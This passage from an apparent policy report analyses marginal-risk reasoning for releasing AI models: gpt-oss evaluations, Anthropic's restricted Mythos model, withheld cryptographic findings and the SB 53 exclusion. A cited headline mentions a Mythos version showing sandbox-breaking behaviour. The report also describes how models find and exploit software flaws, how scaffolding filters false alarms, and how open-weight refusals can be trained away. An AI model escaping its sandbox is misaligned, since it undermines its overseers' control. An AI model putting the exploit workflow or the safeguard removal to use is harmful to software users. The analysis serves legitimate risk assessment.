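For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure how much it added to what existing open models could already do. The version trained for hacking scored 3 percentage points lower than o3 on professional-level challenges, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

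An attacker could overcome some of these failures by trying again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

### What the comparison contributed to the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking even after the extra training. OpenAI separately concluded that the model would not significantly advance open models' biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision" to release the model. They placed more emphasis on the comparison with existing technology than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after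 publishing the weights.

The comparison with similar open models was therefore only one of OpenAI's two arguments for release. If gpt-oss had reached High, it would have been the main argument left, which is the situation NTIA's warning addresses. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would have published a model it considered highly dangerous because others had already done so.

Outsiders could check OpenAI's testing method better than its threshold for classifying a model as High. METR (2025) reviewed the tests under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High classification. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them with METR.

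The choice of expert baseline can change the result. Every model in OpenAI's tests beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63 percent on tacit knowledge, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, or whether a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, could make it more dangerous.

The comparison also depended on when OpenAI made it, because gpt-oss looked less consequential once other companies had released similar models. At first, the main open model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the testing. It found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss on biology tests and cited their progress as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. SecureBio had finished its analysis too early to include either model.

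### How small steps add up

Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. This shifting baseline is the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk alone, because each developer can truthfully claim to have added only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

Suppose that open models cause $1 million of harm a year, and that ten releases each raise the harm by 10 percent. The total after ten releases is:

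$1 million × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $2.6 million

After ten releases, the harm is about 2.6 times its original level, yet a rule that blocked only releases adding more than 20 percent would have allowed all of them. Each release also adds more harm in dollars than the one before. The first adds $100,000 a year and the tenth about $236,000, though both developers would report a 10 percent increase.

Tests may not detect such steps. If an existing model scores 25 percent on a test, a 10 percent improvement is only 2.5 points, and Wallace and colleagues report that some of their margins of error were several points wide. Ten developers in a row could each find no clear difference from the previous model, even if the total increase over the series were large.

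However, a series of releases does not have to add up in this way. If all ten models only match what is already available, total harm may hardly change. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the latest model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor. Anthropic did something similar when it measured Mythos Preview's uplift relative to the tools of 2023.

Wallace and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They advise developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach the High threshold gradually, without any single large improvement. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, goes further and proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety instead of precedent. A developer would have to show that its own model was safe enough, even if a similar one already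 existed.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a single developer cannot stop the baseline from rising. If a release would add $1 million of harm a year but a competitor will publish an equally capable model three months later anyway, holding back prevents only about $250,000 of that harm. The releases of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 during OpenAI's tests show that competing models can appear quickly.

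This reply is strongest when the other models are already public, as they were in the gpt-oss comparison. It is weaker when a developer only predicts that others will release similar models, because the developer's own release may prompt theirs. It is also weaker when applied to governments, which can set rules for many developers at once. Even so, all three open models in the comparison came from Chinese companies, so a US rule on releases by American developers would not have stopped them.

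Supporters of open release also point out that it helps defenders, who can run an open model on their own computers and adapt it without sharing sensitive code with anyone. Mistral quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found that Mistral Large 4 detected flaws in source code about as reliably as other leading models.

A release also adds little for defenders if they can already use an equally good open model. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 51 percent on the security index that Mistral cites, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair flaws. Two other open models scored 56 and 57 percent. Mistral Large 4 may still help organisations that want a model that is European or cheaper to run, but this is a narrower benefit than giving defenders a capability they lacked.

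The most direct answer is to track total risk separately. A developer can then use marginal risk to estimate the effect of its own decision, and an absolute limit to prevent total risk from gradually growing. In the invented example, a limit of twice the original harm would allow seven releases and block the eighth. The eighth developer might think this unfair, since its model adds no more in percentage terms than the earlier ones did, but without a limit no developer would have to stop.

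OpenAI's High threshold works somewhat like this limit, but OpenAI applies it only to its own models, one at a time, and nobody outside the company knows exactly where it lies. Limiting the combined effect of all open models would require an organisation that could measure the total and stop the next release. NTIA recommended monitoring, but not restrictions on the systems available at the time.

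The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, takes no side on whether developers should release weights. It synthesises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

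The report is relevant to the release decision because it concludes, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. It also calls for making societies more resilient, with stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures would help no matter whose model an attacker used, so they are especially useful against open-weight models, whose weights nobody can recall.

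### Open-weight releases in 2026

The developers of three open models prominent in late 2026 also published comparisons with other models, but these measured different things from OpenAI's.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed hacking data from the training material. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, which it promised to publish by 4 November.

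*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Dobler, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the open model below the top level for cyberattacks. This limits what the model can do, regardless of what other open models can already do. If other developers adopted the same limit, it would help slow the rise in the baseline.

OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution about filtering training data. It roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without that reduction. Filtering may work better for exploits, and Moonshot, unlike OpenAI, reports a reduction in the skill it targeted. But gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was poor at long tasks in general, so a model that is much better at such tasks might also be better at hacking, even without hacking data.

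Open models have improved greatly at long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line work, Mistral reports 21 percent for Kimi K3, and Amazon (2026) reports 63.3 percent for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, since Mistral reports 41 percent for Mistral Large 4 and Amazon reports 30.1 percent. Even allowing for a difference of that size, the improvement between the two Kimi models was far larger than the 10 percent steps in the invented example.

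Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, and Nolan (2026) covered the release in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Like OpenAI, Mistral compared its model with existing open ones on misuse, but it compared refusal rates. Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests on average, while Kimi K3 refused 94 percent, GLM-5.3 87 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 percent.

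A high refusal rate can deter casual misuse, and forum members' complaints about refusals suggest that this has some value. But the refusal rate does not measure worst-case risk, for the reason Wallace and colleagues gave. Once an attacker has removed the refusals, the added risk depends on whether the altered model is better at hacking than other altered models. Mistral's figures do not show whether it is, but its security index suggests that at least two open models were already better at finding and reproducing flaws.

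When Amazon announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it published a table comparing Ergo's usefulness with that of seven other open models and five closed ones on tests of coding, science and office work. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on most of the public tests, including the coding benchmark DeepSWE, where it scored 77.9 percent to Ergo's 74.2. Ergo was ahead on Amazon's own coding test, by 65.4 percent to 58.6.

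These scores suggest that Ergo adds little to the general abilities already available, but they are not enough to show that its marginal risk is low. Moonshot reduced its model's exploit-writing ability, so a model with similar coding scores could still be much better at writing exploits. Only a direct test of hacking skill, with refusals removed from both models, would show whether Ergo adds to the hacking ability already available.

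In 2026, Reflection's small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3 came closest to OpenAI's approach. It measured how people performed with each model, which is closer to real misuse than a benchmark score. The baseline had changed a lot since 2025, when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, and it has changed again with K3.1 Pro.

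## Restricting a model that others may soon match: Claude Mythos in 2026

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, anyone could already download similar models. Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was different because it thought the model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. But it expected similar models to become widely available soon. If so, restricting Mythos would prevent harm only for a limited time, and how much this helped would depend on how long the lead lasted and what defenders did in the meantime.

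### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing at Anthropic. Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another went undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had tested heavily with fuzzers.

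The researchers put a project's source code in an isolated environment where Mythos could also run the program, and asked it to find a security flaw. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

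Mythos's biggest advance was in writing exploits. It produced far more working Firefox exploits than Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on about 1,000 open-source projects, it also gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning, so the model could plausibly have increased the number of capable attackers as well as helped existing ones.

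Carlini and colleagues did not train Mythos specifically for hacking. They attribute its hacking abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other developers are working on the same improvements, so they will probably catch up.

Outsiders could not check most of these results at first. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings, which would let it prove later that it already had them. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

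### Who received the model

Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers eventually did, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders secure the most important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic named eleven other launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 further organisations.

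According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations.

### Attempts to reproduce the findings

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that small, cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had shown. Fort works at AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort gave other models, many of them open-weight, the relevant fragments of code from some of Anthropic's best-known examples. All eight models found the flaw behind Mythos's FreeBSD exploit. The older OpenBSD flaw was harder, but gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem in one attempt.

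Critics objected that Fort, not the models, had done the hardest part of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw.

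Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test of intermediate difficulty, described in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the flaw. The five included Opus 4.6 and models from two open-weight families, DeepSeek and Qwen. The table compares the three tests on the OpenBSD flaw.

| Test | Code the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole project, with a different file for each copy | Mythos found the flaw in the course of about 1,000 runs |
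| Semgrep | The file containing the flaw | No fully correct answer from five models with eight attempts each |
| AISLE | The relevant fragment | One of eight models explained the whole flaw |

In Semgrep's test, Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the correct function in all eight attempts, but made it the main finding only once. A person reading those reports would have had to work out which of several warnings mattered. The comparison with Anthropic's result is imperfect, because Mythos could run the program to check suspected flaws and had many more attempts across the project.

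### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A model searching a whole project has to recognise flawed code without also reporting flaws in sound code. Fort's original FreeBSD test measured only recognition. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired one. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs.

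False alarms matter more as the search gets larger. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 would be real. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary code than for repaired functions, which look a lot like flawed ones. But even at 1 percent, there would be about 100 false reports alongside the 10 real ones.

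Fort accepts that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw unaided. But he argues that good software around a model can narrow the search and filter out mistakes, so a cheap model that scans everything may do better than an expensive one that has to guess where to look. Some of Anthropic's evidence supports this. Its researchers used a tool that detects memory errors in a running program, and the tool confirmed all 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had reported in Firefox. An attacker could use similar tools to check a weaker model's reports.

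AISLE's record also shows that AI systems were finding unknown flaws in whole projects before Mythos. By Fort's count, AISLE had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one release. AISLE later cited public security records as evidence that this defensive capability was never exclusive to Mythos. But criminals could not download AISLE's system, which includes its staff's expertise, so AISLE's success weakens Anthropic's claim to novelty more than it weakens the case for keeping Mythos away from attackers.

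The gap was clearer for exploits. Fort told the models about FreeBSD's defences, and they outlined plausible attacks. None found the method Mythos had used to fit its attack into the limited space available, but several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic, AISLE and Semgrep all have products to sell, so tests by a government body are especially useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes Mythos as a step up from earlier models, whose hacking abilities were already improving quickly.

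The institute's tests measured more than recognition because Mythos had to carry out whole attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a real company might have stopped the attack.

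In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How long the lead lasted

Mythos was well ahead when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6. The institute's comparison with GPT-5.5 indicates that Anthropic still led five weeks later.

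On 1 September, almost five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI set that threshold itself, and reaching it does not show that Astra matches Mythos, so five months is only a rough estimate of Mythos' lead. By October, security researchers had also used OpenAI and Google models in the audits that uncovered the PHP flaws.

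When a rival company develops a model with similar capabilities, criminals do not immediately gain access to them. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Whether criminals could get similar help elsewhere therefore depended on what rivals released and to whom, as well as on what their models could do. If each company had dropped its restrictions because the other had a similar model, criminals would have gained access much sooner.

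It is less clear whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos, or when they did. Fort's results suggest that some were useful for analysing flaws from the start, which fits Uren's view that the debate over restricting Mythos was moot. However, the results do not show that any could write exploits as well as Mythos.

### Later versions

In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of them and remained restricted, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Most users therefore waited only two months for a model of this class, though they did not get its full hacking abilities. Anthropic later suspended access to both forms and then restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

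In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It kept the same division between general and restricted access for version 5.2, released on 9 November. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests, such as writing exploits, and an older model answers instead. In early tests, there were about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than with version 5.1, though Anthropic says the protection is just as strong. Large business customers outside the application scheme can also use Mythos 5.2, but only through a product that scans code for flaws.

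By then Mythos's advantage in finding flaws had narrowed. Asked to rediscover 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 percent. Some of these flaws may have been in the models' training data, so the scores could overstate how well either would find new ones. Anthropic also quoted an unnamed security firm, which reported that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tested. Each of the rest had therefore been found by at least one of those models.

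### The value of a delay

A restriction can prevent some harm until similar models arrive, and it can bring lasting benefits if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Against both, an analyst has to set what people lose by not having the model:

value of delay = harm avoided during the delay + later harm avoided through fixes − benefits withheld

As an invented example, suppose unrestricted access would add $40 million of harm a month and give the public $25 million of benefits a month. Suppose also that fixes made during a five-month delay would prevent another $60 million of harm afterwards. The table shows how the result changes, in millions of dollars.

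| Situation | Harm avoided during delay | Later harm avoided | Benefits withheld | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others catch up after five months | 200 | 60 | 125 | 135 |
| Others catch up after one month | 40 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Other models already provide 90 percent of both the harm and the benefits | 20 | 6 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Other models already provide 90 percent of the harm but none of the benefits | 20 | 6 | 125 | −99 |

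The third row is relevant to AISLE's argument. If other models could already do most of what Mythos did, restricting it prevented little harm, but defenders also lost little by going without it. In the fourth row, a restriction does more harm than good because people lose benefits they cannot get elsewhere, such as help with science or ordinary programming. Releasing Fable in June reduced this loss by giving the public those benefits while keeping some of the hacking abilities restricted.

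Nobody has measured the harm that the restriction prevented. Halstead and Righetti estimated the harm from destructive worms at $1–10 billion a year, or roughly $0.4–4 billion over five months. That would probably overstate the harm avoided by restricting Mythos, because the estimate assumes an open-weight model without safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have monitored and banned users even after a general release.

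The benefit from fixes depends on how many flaws maintainers repaired, and at least at first they repaired far fewer than Mythos found. To avoid overwhelming maintainers, Anthropic had people check each serious report before sending it, so human labour became the bottleneck. Its disclosure policy allows up to 135 days before it publishes details of a flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August, less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Flaws that partners found in June could easily have remained unpatched in September. For similar reasons, some respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey had doubted that four months of early access would be enough.

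Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides some evidence of progress. One of its engineers, quoted by Pogorelec, said each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in Mozilla's scans. Fixes made with one model may therefore protect well against attackers with a similar model but less well against those with a better one.

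Companies and governments still considered defenders unprepared months after the restriction began. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that defenders had only months before AI-powered attacks on advanced systems, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave a similar warning in late August. If these warnings were right, a longer delay would have been valuable, but no single developer could have guaranteed one.

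### The withheld cryptographic findings

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide how to handle dangerous discoveries their models had already made. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and withheld their methods.

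Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Financial Times that the withheld discoveries did concern algorithms in current use, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). The centre's chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid.

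A delay is more useful here than for an ordinary software flaw because the remedy takes longer. Organisations have to replace the vulnerable cryptography throughout their systems with post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and organisations with fewer resources may take longer. But secrecy cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored to decrypt later.

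The US National Security Agency reportedly wanted to go further than withholding the methods. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, describes a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. By this account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

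The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. A pause would then give defenders less warning without stopping their adversaries.

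Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument. VandeHei's report that Google had also told the government of progress supports it less strongly. But all three companies have exceptionally capable models, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how soon a less advanced laboratory would succeed.

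Pausing the research makes more sense if adversaries are more likely to steal it than to reproduce it, since they cannot steal research that nobody has done. If they are likely to make the same discoveries themselves within a year or two, continuing the research gives defenders a better chance of replacing the vulnerable systems first.

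## Laws and company rules that discount what is already available

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose a baseline when they decided how to release gpt-oss and Mythos. Some laws and company policies set the baseline in advance by defining risk so that certain kinds of already available help do not count. Their wording can determine whether a developer has to assess a danger at all.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the first of three similar state laws, works mainly through disclosure. It defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model of this kind. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

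### What SB 53 leaves out

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
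2. carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the risk from information in a model's output when that information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. The public source must not itself be a foundation model. The law defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers added the exclusion in a set of amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

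The exclusion applies only if all four of its conditions hold. The examples are invented.

| Condition | Clear case | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|
| The risk comes from information the model outputs | A written answer to a question | Code that the model writes and then runs |
| The information is publicly accessible | A textbook in a public library | A leaked file on a criminal forum |
| The public version has a substantially similar form | The same passage, slightly reworded | A summary of several papers |
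| The source is not a foundation model | A government website | A web page copied from a chatbot's answer |

The first condition means the exclusion has little bearing on AI agents that carry out attacks, because an agent that breaks into a network does more than give someone information. The exclusion also makes little difference to hacking advice, because the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. If a person directs the attack, the model's help generally falls outside the definition, whether or not the advice was already public. The exclusion therefore matters most for advice about weapons.

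SB 53 does not define "publicly accessible". Availability is a matter of degree, but a developer applying the exclusion has to treat information as either accessible or not. For example, a journal article behind an expensive paywall has been published, but many people can't afford to read it.

Under the last condition, a company cannot exclude a risk just because a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model already gives the same answer. The comparison is closest to the baseline of current internet search without AI, but it has no fixed date, so the exclusion grows as people publish more. AI output could expand the exclusion too, if a court treated a website full of chatbot answers as a separate source. Specialised AI tools might also count as public sources, because a model trained only on narrow scientific data may not be a foundation model.

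Even without the exclusion, a developer could argue that a model does not "materially contribute" to an attack by repeating an easily found document, but the exclusion makes that argument unnecessary. The exclusion also affects reporting after an attack. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and if the exclusion covers the risk, the developer has no duty to report the harm on that ground.

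### Three invented requests

Suppose a user wants to make a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people. The user's intentions and the possible harm are the same in each of the following cases, and only the model's help differs.

In the first case, the user asks for a passage from a scientific paper that anyone can read free on the journal's website, and the model repeats it. The exclusion clearly applies. It would probably still apply if the model reworded the passage. It is less certain to apply to a translation because, although the facts would be the same, a user who could not read the original would gain something.

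In the second case, the user asks for a plan, and the model takes facts from 40 public papers, chooses methods that work together and puts them in order. The exclusion applies if "information" means the separate facts, which are all public. It does not apply if "information" means the plan, because no public source offers the plan in a substantially similar form. The second reading fits the wording better, since the reference to form would add little if scattered facts were enough. But a developer could reasonably argue for the first.

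OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The framework's lowest tier for weapons risks includes gathering public information "within distinct domains". The next tier covers meaningful help to novices, such as detailed, relevant information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. A plan that combines several fields of science could belong in either tier, depending on how hard it was to assemble.

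In the third case, the user describes failed experiments over several weeks, and the model works out what went wrong each time. No public source contains a diagnosis of this user's experiments, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The developer could reply that each piece of advice appears in some troubleshooting guide, which may be true for a common mistake. OpenAI likewise puts help with common failures in its lowest tier and accurate, successful troubleshooting in the next one. In the Active Site trial, most people who had the published information still could not complete the work, which is a reason to treat coaching separately.

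Developers assess whole models rather than single answers, so a model that can give all three kinds of help is still subject to the law even though the first kind is excluded. The distinction between kinds of help matters more when developers choose tests, because asking for textbook facts mostly measures help that is excluded, while testing planning and troubleshooting measures help that may not be.

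### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording for the exclusion as California's SB 53, according to the New York State Senate text of the amendment. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, bringing several key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. A version of the bill from before final passage used the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the final definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, and the law firm Latham & Watkins also reports that the exclusions match. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

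In California, the developer applies the exclusion in its own risk assessment. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so its auditors may be among the first outsiders to examine how a company has interpreted the exclusion.

California has no regular process for revising the exclusion. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the exclusion, or to consider whether public sources have changed.

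Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign it normally have to arrange independent external evaluations of their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip these evaluations by demonstrating that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code. Comparable benchmark scores are one of the criteria. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for such models.

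*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the code, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models to explain the purpose. A company that trains all three at once could demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, which would then need little further work.

Under the EU rule, developers therefore compare their model with one that someone has shown to be acceptable, so similarity is some evidence of safety. In the usual marginal-risk argument, by contrast, the existing model may itself be dangerous. The EU rule could still allow gradual drift if developers used one exempt model to justify exempting the next. Requiring every comparison to use a fully evaluated model would prevent most of that drift.

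### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Company policies can also let a competitor's behaviour affect which safeguards a model needs. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI takes into account what is already available when it chooses which risks to track, sets thresholds and decides on safeguards.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk is "net new". A risk is net new if the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI says it drew its criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

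The High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities also uses a 2021 baseline. It compares the help a model gives novices with the help they would get from unlimited access to that year's tools. The High threshold for hacking has no dated baseline. It depends on whether the model removes existing bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating attacks from start to finish.

For safeguards, the comparison is with other companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from rivals' models when it judges whether a model's protections are sufficient. A section titled "Marginal risk" goes further. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. (Critical is the level above High.) It may do so only if it:

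1. rigorously confirms that this has happened;
2. judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

A rival's release can therefore change how well OpenAI has to protect a model, but not whether that model counts as High in biology. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the full policy also covers one that develops it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

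The fourth condition offers little protection when the rival has no effective safeguards. If the rival publishes its model's weights and users can train away the refusals, almost any monitoring by OpenAI would be more protective. Protection then depends mostly on the second condition, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

That judgement depends on how many attackers would switch to the rival's model. Weaker safeguards might, for example, let 300 more people a year get harmful help from a company's model. If 95 percent of them would otherwise have got equally good help from the rival, the change gives 15 people help they would not have had, but if only half would have switched, that number rises to 150. The Talos logs and the forum posts suggest that determined attackers switch but some others give up after a refusal, so a company could easily underestimate the harm from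 weakening its safeguards.

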